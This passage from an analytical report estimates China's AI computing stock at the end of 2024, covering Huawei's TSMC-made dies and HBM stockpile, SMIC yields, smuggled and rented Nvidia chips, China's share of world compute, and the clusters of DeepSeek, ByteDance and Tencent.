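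McGuire goes further and suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. He points out that the chips on Huawei's roadmap for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C, which is strange if Huawei could already get the 910C's dies made in China. Patel and colleagues disagree, and include dies from both foundries in their totals. The die count is compatible with either view, because it shows only that Huawei didn't need SMIC for these chips. No public teardown covers enough of the chips to tell how many of their dies SMIC made.

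### The memory stockpile

Huawei also had to buy its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad, because Chinese companies made hardly any. The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. In all, China obtained about 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung.

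The chips of 2024 needed far fewer:

400,000 × 4 + 50,000 × 8 = 2 million stacks

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got about 80 per cent of the stockpile of 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Even with packaging losses, Huawei had several million left at the end of 2024. The whole stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough for at least a year of planned production.

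So dies and memory were both left over at the end of the year, and something else must have limited production in 2024. Packaging capacity may have been one limit. Many of the parts also arrived late, with over half of the memory coming in December, and Huawei had only begun sending 910Cs to a few large customers for testing that autumn. Memory became the tightest limit later. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM around the end of 2025, and noted that China was asking the US to relax its controls on memory but not those on TSMC or lithography machines.

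Much of what Huawei sold in 2024 was a Chinese design built around Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so its growing sales were weaker evidence than they seemed that China could make its own AI chips. The origin of the parts doesn't affect an estimate of computing power, since a TSMC die runs just as fast in a Huawei chip. But it matters a great deal to the claim that China would build its own chip industry and overtake the United States, because a stockpile of foreign parts runs out. By December 2024, the TSMC die and the link to Sophgo were public, but the total of 2 million dies and that month's rush for memory were not.

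### What the yield reports meant

Press reports disagree about the yield of Ascend chips. In November 2024, Reuters put the 910C's at about 20 per cent and the 910B's at 50 per cent, as summarised in Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). An earlier Korean report had said that four in five 910Bs were defective. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found that report's wording ambiguous, because it could mean either that the chips were useless or that they had flaws but could run with some parts switched off. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the yield had doubled in a year to nearly 40 per cent, enough to make the production line profitable for the first time. CSIS's sources said this was wrong and that the yield was still 20 per cent. CSIS thought the Financial Times's sources might have counted chips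 that worked at reduced performance.

A simple model of defects helps to choose between these numbers. If flaws fall randomly on a wafer, then

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)

and larger dies do much worse than small ones. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors at 50 to 70 per cent, and one recent phone processor has an area of 137 square millimetres. Taking the 70 per cent, the formula gives 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and a 910B die made on the same line would yield about 18 per cent. For the 910B to reach 50 per cent, the phone processors would have to reach 87 per cent. CSIS's figure of 20 per cent therefore fits SMIC much better than the higher ones do.

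The 50 per cent figure is roughly what Reuters's sources would have seen if they were describing 910Bs with dies made by TSMC. TSMC's yield for Nvidia was about 41.5 per cent in 2020, when it began making the A100, which has a die of 826 square millimetres. From that yield, the same formula gives 49 per cent for a die the size of the 910B's. The match may be a coincidence, and the formula ignores dies that work partially.

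Yields matter less for the 2024 total than the attention they received suggests. At a 20 per cent yield, 500,000 good dies take about 31,000 wafers, and at 50 per cent they take 12,500. CSIS puts SMIC's output of this class of wafer at 20,000 a month, so even at the lower yield the dies would have used only 13 per cent of a year's production. SMIC could have made all of the 2024 dies if Huawei had been willing to give up some phone processors and pay for the waste. Even exact figures for SMIC's capacity and yield therefore wouldn't have been enough to work out how many Ascends there were or who made them.

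The November report was also misleading about production volume. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024), it said that Huawei would start mass-producing the 910C in early 2025 but that US restrictions would make it hard to meet demand. Huawei made around 600,000 of the chips in 2025 because it had the TSMC dies, whereas a reader of the report would reasonably have expected SMIC's poor yield to keep volumes small.

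### Software, and who trained on Ascends

In June 2024, Wang Tao, an executive at a Huawei-linked innovation centre, told a forum that there was "not much difference" between the 910B and Nvidia's A100 for training large models. The two chips are close in peak speed, but users' experience did not match his claim.

Nvidia's advantage lies partly in CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips without controlling every detail of the hardware. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. In September 2024, the Financial Times reported that even Huawei's employees found it "difficult and unstable to use" and that it often crashed. CSIS's sources said that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had tested it and thought a workable alternative to Nvidia was years away. Many of the Ascends that customers bought sat idle.

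Few labs used Ascend chips to train important models. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. They counted a model as notable if it was among the best of its time, widely cited or historically important, and included only models whose developers disclosed their hardware. Epoch AI examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90 per cent had used Western hardware.

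Both counts partly reflect chip supply before 2024, because a model released that year might have started training in 2023, when the 910B was scarce. They also miss models whose hardware is undisclosed. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a later survey, found no hardware information for at least 40 per cent of top models. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab it found that had documented training on Ascends. But the missing models are unlikely to account for much Ascend training, because labs using Huawei's chips have a political reason to advertise the fact, while labs with smuggled Nvidia chips have a reason to keep quiet.

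DeepSeek's later experience also suggests that the 180,000 H100e of 2024 were more useful for inference than for training a frontier model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, with help from engineers sent by Huawei, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Cambricon as a cleaner test of SMIC

Cambricon's output is easier to estimate than Huawei's because Cambricon is a listed company. According to its 2025 annual report, it produced 127,673 chips that year, up 409.84 per cent on the year before. Dividing by 5.0984 gives 25,042 for 2024. Epoch AI treats this as the number of Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip, sold that year. Cambricon's largest customer provided 79 per cent of its revenue, which matches reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the chips.

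At 0.26 H100e each, they add only about 6,500 H100e to China's total. Other Chinese designers add a little more. DIGITIMES, again citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei accounts for over 75 per cent of China's AI chip production. If Huawei made 450,000 chips, the other designers together made fewer than 150,000, and most of those were probably weaker than Huawei's.

Cambricon's output of the Siyuan 590 is mainly useful as evidence about SMIC, which makes the chip on the same 7-nanometre process it offers Huawei. There is no sign that Cambricon had a hidden stockpile of TSMC dies, so its 25,000 chips are probably a better guide than Huawei's output to what a Chinese AI chip company could get from SMIC in 2024. The figure understates what SMIC could produce, because Huawei was a bigger customer and had first call on its wafers. Cambricon's sales of the chip rose to about 110,000 in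 2025.

### Was SMIC catching up anyway?

That growth supports the argument that Huawei's 2024 output shouldn't be dismissed as foreign silicon, because TSMC's dies only covered a gap while SMIC expanded, and SMIC would soon have supplied as many. There was good evidence for this. CSIS reported that SMIC had acquired unused American tools from three other Chinese factories, in a deal agreed in late 2024, and aimed to raise its 7-nanometre output from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by then, and calculated that it could supply more than a million Ascend dies a year with a small percentage of its capacity.

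Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 makes it possible to check. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends that year, or 880,000 H100e, nearly five times the computing power of 2024:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM from the 2024 stockpile, some of it freed up by smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
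| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The objection is right about dies. The two versions of the 950 add up to 1.07 million chips, each with two logic dies made by SMIC. Huawei helped by shrinking each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which fits more dies on each wafer. At the defect rate estimated above, it would also raise SMIC's yield from 18 to 35 per cent. But the resulting chip is weaker, at about 0.5 H100e compared with nearly 0.8 for the 910C.

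It is only partly right about whole chips. About 990,000 of the 1.5 million could have both Chinese dies and Chinese memory, which comes to roughly 500,000 H100e, or almost three times Huawei's entire 2024 output. But three-quarters of those use the slower memory, with half the bandwidth of a 910C, and Huawei intends them for the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's prompt, where bandwidth matters less. Patel and colleagues had forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but they underestimated Huawei's willingness to do without HBM.

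The remaining third of the 2026 chips depend on foreign memory, most of it bought before the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out during 2026.

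## How to add up the total and compare it with the rest of the world

At the end of 2024, Chinese companies probably owned AI chips equivalent to about 680,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of the world's stock. The true figure could easily be anywhere between 500,000 and 1 million. These figures exclude the chips they rented from cloud providers, which nobody has counted for 2024.

### The chips Chinese companies owned

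Adding up the estimates for legal purchases, smuggling and Chinese production gives:

| Chips | Best estimate (H100e) | Plausible range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 62,000 | 19,000–62,000 |
| A800 | 38,000 | 29,000–50,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 94,000–144,000 |
| H20 | 144,000 | 111,000–187,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 130,000 | 40,000–400,000 |
| Huawei Ascend | 180,000 | 100,000–240,000 |
| Cambricon | 6,500 | No published range |
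| **Total** | **about 680,000** | **about 500,000–1 million** |

The smuggling figure is midway between two published medians, Grunewald and Fist's 103,000 and Epoch AI's 159,000. The total would be about 650,000 with the first and about 707,000 with the second. These totals are close only because all their other figures are the same, so their closeness is little evidence that the size of the stock is well known.

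The low ends in the table add up to about 400,000 H100e and the high ends to about 1.09 million, but to reach either, every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors in legal purchases, smuggling and Huawei's output are independent, they partly cancel. The usual rule is to square each group's distance from its best estimate, add the squares and take the square root:

- upward: √(82,000² + 270,000² + 60,000²) = about 288,000
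- downward: √(108,000² + 90,000² + 80,000²) = about 162,000

That gives a range of about 520,000 to 970,000. The rule is only approximate for ranges this lopsided, so the table rounds outward. Smuggling accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the upward sum of squares, so perfect figures for Huawei and the H20 would hardly lower the top of the range.

Some of the errors are probably correlated. Epoch AI infers all the legal Nvidia counts from revenue, so if it misjudged how much of that revenue comes from bare chips, every count is off in the same direction. The estimates for the two versions of the Ascend use the same uncertain conversion factor. Other errors offset each other. If the split of spending between A800s and H800s is wrong, one count is too high and the other too low. A company that could get enough H20s or Ascends also had less reason to go to a smuggler. The table may count some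 A100s twice, once as legal and once as smuggled.

### What the total leaves out

The table includes only one Chinese designer besides Huawei, Cambricon. ChinaTalk lists eight more, including Alibaba's T-Head (470,000 chips) and Baidu's Kunlunxin (200,000), but its counts mostly run to 2025 or 2026. Chips from those eight average about 0.16 H100e each. If all the designers other than Huawei made at most 150,000 chips in 2024, and Cambricon made 25,000 of them, the rest would add at most about 20,000 H100e at that average. Chinese purchases of AMD chips before the 2022 controls add less than 1,000 H100e.

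Failed chips would lower the total. Epoch AI ignores them in its world figures because the stock grows much faster than chips wear out. That argument is slightly weaker for China, whose stock roughly tripled in 2024 while the world's more than quadrupled. Still, if a tenth of the chips bought before 2024 had failed, China would have lost only about 22,000 H100e.

Chips that had arrived but weren't yet running matter more. If it took three months to put a delivered chip into use, then 49,000 H100e of H20s, 45,000 of Ascends and about 43,000 of smuggled chips were not yet running at the end of December, and the working stock was closer to 540,000. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold everything it produced, but warns that this may be wrong.

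Even the working chips weren't all in use. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes a temporary glut in 2024, after many companies that had rushed to build large models in 2023 stopped training new ones. Demand for inference was growing quickly but wasn't yet enough to use the idle chips. The 680,000 is therefore an estimate of what Chinese companies had bought or made, which was a good deal more than they used.

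### Rented compute in 2024

In August 2024, Reuters reported that state-linked Chinese organisations were getting around the chip controls by renting access to advanced US chips and AI models from Amazon's cloud and its competitors, based on public tender documents (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024, *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals to access high-end*). Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, counts at least eleven state-linked organisations that have sought such access. Some of them wanted finished models. According to Verdict, Sichuan University planned a platform that would buy its output from OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. This uses foreign chips but doesn't let the university train its own model.

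Large companies were renting too. TweakTown's *Loophole* cites a report by The Information that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, rented Nvidia's best chips from the American company Oracle, and that China Telecom had similar arrangements with other providers. Those chips were in the United States.

Renting chips remotely was generally legal because US export rules covered the movement of goods, software and technology, and a chip in a Texas data centre doesn't move when someone in Beijing runs a program on it. As Tan explains, BIS could have attached conditions on remote use when it licensed chips for data centres abroad, but had not. BIS had even less power inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

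In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a "know your customer" rule that would have required US cloud services to verify and report users of large AI models. In April 2026 ChinaTalk was still calling for the government to put it into force. The House also passed a bill in 2024 to extend export controls to remote access, but it stalled in the Senate.

The rule would have produced the missing number for American providers, but not for Asian ones. Without it, outsiders depend on providers to disclose the number voluntarily. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

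### Why the later rental estimates don't fit 2024

ChinaTalk's April 2026 simulation put rented compute at about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Most of the evidence behind that figure is too recent for it to be added to the 680,000. The biggest influence on the result is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, followed by Tencent's and Alibaba's projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk attributes the size of the estimate partly to the leading-edge chips in these projects.

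The deals Tan describes show how much of this came after 2024. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia by November 2025. A month later, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. At about 2.5 H100e each, the Tencent chips alone equal about 38,000 H100e. Nvidia only began delivering B200s in the last quarter of 2024, so hardly anyone could have rented them by the end of that year.

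A second estimate, from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The top figure is all the compute available for commercial rent in the world. King starts from the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts China's own chips, those of companies that don't run clouds, and what the leading US labs use. The bottom figure comes from press reports of particular deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it. But ChinaTalk relies on the same kind of reports, so the two estimates don't confirm each other, and both describe the market of 2025 and 2026 rather than 2024.

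A crude estimate for 2024 assumes that Chinese companies rented the same share of the world's chips then as later. ChinaTalk's later figure of one million is about 5 per cent of a world total of 20 million, and 5 per cent of the 6.9 million H100e that existed at the end of 2024 is about 350,000. The real amount was probably well below that, because the large Southeast Asian projects were still growing. It could have been tens of thousands or more than a hundred thousand, so it is safer to list the amount as unknown than to add a number to the total.

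Chips rented abroad could have added to China's training capacity in 2024, including the most useful part of it, since companies could rent H100s there. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. That doubt seems mistaken, because the delay that matters in training is between chips in the same cluster, and a developer can wait an extra fraction of a second for progress reports.

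### ChinaTalk's two totals of 2.8 million

ChinaTalk's headline figure for China is 2.8 million H100e, four times the total for the end of 2024. Its supply-side count adds up four sources:

- legal foreign chips: about 460,000
- smuggled chips: 452,000
- Chinese-made chips: 904,000
- rented chips: 1,026,000

Without the rented chips, that leaves about 1.8 million, so well over half of the chips Chinese companies owned by early 2026 had reached them after 2024. ChinaTalk gives a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total including rented chips. As with its smuggling total, the ends of this range are almost exactly the sums of the low and high ends of the component ranges, so it is probably too wide.

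A companion article reached the same 2.8 million from the demand side, and its author didn't see the first number until both had finished. ChinaTalk's demand-side calculation has three steps:

- China's AI services need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Deployed inference chips work about 55 per cent of the time, so the services need 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
- Training needs another 128,000, for about 558,000 in all.
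- Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment, so the fleet is 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the last step divides 558,000 by a guess of 20 per cent. ChinaTalk points out that a guess of 10 per cent would give 5.6 million chips, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million. The method also seems to contain an error. If 20 per cent is the share of chips at work at any moment, only the number of chips at work should be divided by it, but the 558,000 includes idle ones. Averaged over a year, the training chips are equivalent to about 34,000 running continuously. The total would then be (237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20, or about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

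An official Chinese figure provides another rough check. According to a government speech linked in a reader's comment under the ChinaTalk supply-side article, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's count without rentals, but only about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit operations.

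None of this helps much with 2024, because the demand-side article describes services in early 2026, and Chinese companies were running far fewer of them a year earlier.

### China's share, and which way it was moving

Epoch AI's quarterly sales data add up to 6.88 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2024. Nvidia made 4.69 million of them, Google 0.94 million, AMD 0.55 million, Amazon 0.53 million and Huawei 0.18 million. China's 680,000 was therefore about 10 per cent of the total, or 8 per cent without smuggled chips. (Smuggled chips don't change the world total, because Nvidia recorded them as sales to someone else.)

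The world total is uncertain too. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* starts from 10 million H100e around the end of 2024, which would lower China's share to about 7 per cent. But if Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's prices everywhere, both China and the rest of the world had more chips than it estimates, and China's share changes less than either total.

A country's share of the stock falls when its share of new chips is smaller than its share of old ones. That appears to be what happened in 2024:

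| | End of 2023 | Added in 2024 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (H100e) | 217,000 | 461,000 | 678,000 |
| World (H100e) | 1.57 million | 5.31 million | 6.88 million |
| China's share | 14% | 9% | 10% |

China's starting share of 14 per cent is probably too high. The count of its A100s may include some from 2020 and 2021, while the world figures begin in 2022. Counting only the A100s implied by Epoch AI's data for China, which come to 22,000 H100e, lowers the share to 11 per cent. The world figures for 2023 also cover only Nvidia and Google. Epoch AI says the other makers had under 10 per cent of production in early 2024. In its own table they account for about 25 per cent of the H100e for that quarter, but mostly in models that had barely gone on sale in 2023. Allowing 10 per cent for the other makers lowers China's starting share to about 10 per cent.

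So China's share was probably falling, though perhaps not by much. Keeping it level would have required smuggling in 200,000 to 400,000 H100e during the year, depending on the starting share. That is above both published medians but within the plausible range. If Chinese companies rented far more computing power in 2024 than in 2023, the share of the world's computing power they could use may have fallen less than the share they owned.

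The fall came during a year of very fast growth in China. Chinese buyers paid about $82,000 per H100e for H20s, while Epoch AI's price for an H100 is $25,000, so a dollar spent on H20s bought less than a third as much computing speed. Customers outside China also received about 508,000 H100e of B200s in the last quarter, more than China added from all sources in the whole year.

### Four published shares

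Four figures for China's share are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Share | Date | Chinese chips counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | May 2025 | Chips in known clusters located in China | Known clusters worldwide |
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips, and Huawei's | Leading chips sold since 2022 |
| About 8% | End of 2025 | The same, plus smuggled chips | Leading chips sold since 2022 |
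| "An eighth" | April 2026 | Legal, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips | About 20 million H100e |

The 15 per cent figure for China comes from Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters, which puts about three-quarters of the world's performance in the United States. The list counts clusters by location, so a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia counts for Malaysia, but as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it. The list also includes only known clusters. If it misses a larger proportion of American companies' data centres than of China's, it overstates China's share, which may be why the 15 per cent is so much higher than the shares based on sales.

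The figure of just over 5 per cent is based on ownership and excludes smuggled and rented chips. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which adds that China's share has decreased over time, consistent with the fall in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock, and adding it gives the 8 per cent. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that its world total had been about 5 per cent too high, but correcting this would raise a 5 per cent share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

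ChinaTalk's "eighth" is really 14 per cent (2.8 million out of 20 million). Legal imports and Chinese-made chips make up about 7 per cent, somewhat more than in Epoch AI's estimate because ChinaTalk includes the smaller Chinese designers. Smuggled chips bring the share to 9 per cent, and rented chips add the other 5 points. Companies such as Oracle still own the rented chips, which also count towards those companies' shares, so subtracting 14 per cent from 100 would understate what the rest of the world owns.

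The closest match for the end of 2024 is the 8 per cent figure that includes smuggled chips, and the equivalent at that time was about 10 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is a poorer match because it is from a year later and excludes smuggled chips.

### The same calculation in December 2024

A careful reader at the time could have come surprisingly close to the present total. Public figures supported about 320,000 to 370,000 H100e of legal Nvidia chips, and Caijing's count of 300,000 Ascends was equivalent to about 102,000 more. Smuggling would have added a little under 30,000 H100e based on reported cases, or about 90,000 based on the number of sellers. The total would have been roughly 450,000 to 560,000 H100e, about a quarter below the present estimate. Most of the shortfall comes from Huawei and smuggling, for which better evidence appeared later.

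Epoch AI's method for estimating the world total needed only public information. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from early 2022 to July 2024 was $111 billion. Subtracting networking revenue and dividing by likely chip prices gave the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, and Google's own chips added about 650,000. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July was enough for 730,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Continuing at that rate to December adds 1.2 million, for a world total of about 5 million.

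China's share would then have been 9 to 11 per cent, almost the same as with hindsight, because the reader would have underestimated China and the world by similar proportions. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch AI allowed for an H100 price from $20,000 to $40,000, and over that range the share varies from about 7 to 13 per cent.

The reader could also have worked out that China's share of the world total was falling. China had provided about 19 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the October 2023 rules and about 13 per cent of its total revenue in 2024, and the press had reported that the H20 offered little computing speed for its price. For rented chips, there were only tender documents and reports of individual deals, which were not enough to calculate a total.

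## How much of the total a single Chinese lab could train on

Even the best-equipped Chinese AI company probably owned less than a fifth of China's 680,000 H100e at the end of 2024. DeepSeek used 0.3 per cent of that total to train V3, the best-documented Chinese training run of the year. The leading American companies each had roughly five to fifteen times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, though one widely quoted chip count put two Chinese companies level with Meta.

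### Why the chips have to sit together

At every step of a training run, the chips must combine their adjustments to the weights before continuing. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3's cluster took about 20 seconds per step and processed 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, training on all 14.8 trillion tokens took 54 days and about 235,000 steps.

If DeepSeek had put half of those chips in another city, connected by a 100-gigabit-per-second line, sending a two-byte update for each of V3's 671 billion weights would have taken about 107 seconds. The chips would have been idle for five times as long as they were computing. Faster lines or less frequent exchanges would shorten the delay, so training across distant sites is possible, but a lab can't simply add up its chips in different places.

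Links between servers matter within a building too. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights (37 billion for V3) to process each token. The experts are on different servers, so tokens have to travel between servers in nearly all of the model's 61 layers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication takes about as long as the arithmetic, so doing one after the other would have halved the speed.

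The H800 made training on many chips together harder, because Nvidia had cut the links between the eight chips in each server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's engineers gave every chip its own fast connection to the network between servers, avoided the training method that sends the most traffic within a server, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also wrote software that let the chips communicate and compute at the same time. Communication took up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, but the chips still reached 39 to 44 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts the operations. H100s would also have needed some of their units for communication, so the slower links probably slowed DeepSeek only modestly, though they could have slowed a less skilled lab much more.

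CSIS suggests a far larger penalty. It cites a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results, and attributes this to their using H800s instead of H100s. The difference between the chips can't explain the upper figure, because an H100 would have to run at more than 150 per cent of its peak speed to be four times as fast as DeepSeek's H800s. Liang was more likely talking about weaknesses in Chinese labs' training methods and data.

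The H20's links are as fast as the H100's, but it computes at 15 per cent of the speed. With 2,048 H20s, DeepSeek would have needed about a year to do V3's 54 days of training. Finishing in 54 days would have taken about 13,700 H20s. That is still feasible for a large company, although Zhao and colleagues note that the chance of a breakdown rises in proportion to the size of the system. But matching the computing speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s, more than two-thirds of those delivered to China in 2024.

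### Idle chips and "fake" clusters

Many of China's chips were in no position to train a large model. In November 2024 Caijing and the technology site TMTPost both published long articles on idle data centres, which ChinaTalk later summarised. An Lin, who directs a research centre at Alibaba Cloud, described three kinds of "10,000-chip cluster":

- A fake one belongs to a company that owns 10,000 chips but keeps them in several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each.
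- A pseudo one has all its chips in one data centre, but the operator splits them between separate models.
- A true one can train a single model on all 10,000 chips at once.

A split cluster can still be useful, since labs need to run many small experiments as well as large training runs. Scattered chips are less useful for training, although they can run models for users. ChinaTalk's summary doesn't give the number of clusters of each kind.

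TMTPost estimated that China's AI computing centres supplied 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million of them, a utilisation rate of about 32 per cent. That is equivalent to roughly 390,000 chips available around the clock, of which 130,000 were busy. The estimate seems to cover perhaps half of the AI chips then in China, so it may not reflect usage in the largest companies' private clusters. V3's 39 to 44 per cent is a different measure, the share of peak speed that the chips reached while they were working. A chip that is busy 32 per cent of the time and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed while busy delivers about 13 per cent of its theoretical maximum output.

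Much of the idle capacity belonged to local governments and state-owned telecom companies. Caijing found at least 30 tenders for local AI computing centres in 2024, worth 27.5 billion yuan. The buyers often had no experience running one. The telecom companies bought many Ascend chips, which customers found harder to use. China Mobile alone invited bids for more than 9,200 Ascend servers, or about 37,000 to 74,000 chips. By September, renting Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States.

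Low rents and idle chips don't prove that China had enough chips, because a surplus of small, poorly run clusters could exist alongside a shortage of large, good ones. A lab that needs 10,000 connected chips can't assemble them from fifty centres with 200 each, however cheap they are.

Timing also mattered. During the 2023 rush to build models, one large firm paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices for chips. TMTPost reported that by October 2024 only about 10 per cent of China's 188 officially approved models were still in training, though ChinaTalk warns that this figure has no source. Cloud providers told Caijing that they had enough computing power for the short term but not the long term, and some engineers expected the glut to last until mid-2025.

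### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI for trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export controls. CSIS, citing the Financial Times, reports that only four other Chinese companies had that many by mid-2022, all of them major technology firms. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s were equivalent to about 3,200 H100e.

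DeepSeek published V3 and its technical report at the end of December 2024. The report describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million chip-hours, of which 2.664 million were for the main stage of training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the full 2.788 million chip-hours cost $5.576 million. The report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments, but much of the later coverage ignored the exclusion.

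Anyone could check whether so few chips were enough. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token:

- 6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens = about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = about 9.6 billion chip-seconds
- 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 billion = about 343 trillion operations per second per chip

That is 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak and only 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak, the relevant peak for much of V3's training. The claim therefore doesn't require hidden chips. Citing the analyst Ben Thompson, CSIS adds that many of V3's design choices make sense only for a lab with slow links between its chips.

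None of this shows how many chips DeepSeek had in total. By the end of 2024, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July interview with Liang, had passed on a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that the company had about 50,000 Hopper chips. Patel and colleagues gave more detail at the end of January 2025, and CSIS lists their full breakdown:

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
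| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| A100 (not part of the 50,000) | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| **Total** | **60,000** | **about 28,000** |

The 50,000 Hopper chips are thus equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. Some of the H20s were still on order. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them at more than one site, and used them for trading, serving users and research. The estimate also relies on anonymous industry sources. The H100s are the hardest to check, because DeepSeek could not have bought them legally and had good reason not to disclose them.

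If the estimate is right, V3's final run used a small part of DeepSeek's capacity. Ten thousand H800s provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the run used about 3 per cent of that. The rest would have been available for the experiments that the $5.576 million cost figure excludes.

Later evidence hints at a smaller fleet. Zhao and colleagues write that V3's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited DeepSeek to just over 2,000. That is odd for a company with 10,000 H800s, unless the rest were already in separate clusters. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes a recording in which Liang tells investors about a fleet of 20,000 chips. The recording may not be genuine, as *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the comments only as "widely attributed" to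 him. A fleet of 20,000 in 2026 would be hard to reconcile with 50,000 Hoppers in early 2025, although it happens to equal the combined number of H800s and H100s in the table.

Liang said in the July 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is fairly good evidence that the controls were affecting a leading Chinese lab, because he was speaking to a Chinese publication before DeepSeek was famous abroad and had little to gain from claiming a shortage.

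### ByteDance and Tencent

In December 2024 the research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent had each acquired about 230,000 Hopper chips that year. Only Microsoft had acquired more (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*). The two Chinese companies appeared to be level with Meta, which had acquired 224,000, and ahead of Amazon and Google.

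The comparison depends on which Hopper chips the two companies bought. A Financial Times article that Today in the Markets reposted says the orders were for chips "including the H20 model", but doesn't give the H20's share. Heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* says the companies buy the cut-down H800 and H20. TMTPost's *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (2024) says the same 230,000 chips were H100s and H200s, which would make each nearly seven times as powerful as an H20.

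Almost all of them must have been H20s, because by 2024 that was the only Hopper chip Nvidia could sell to Chinese companies without a licence. If every chip was an H20, each company gained

230,000 × 0.15 = 34,500 H100e

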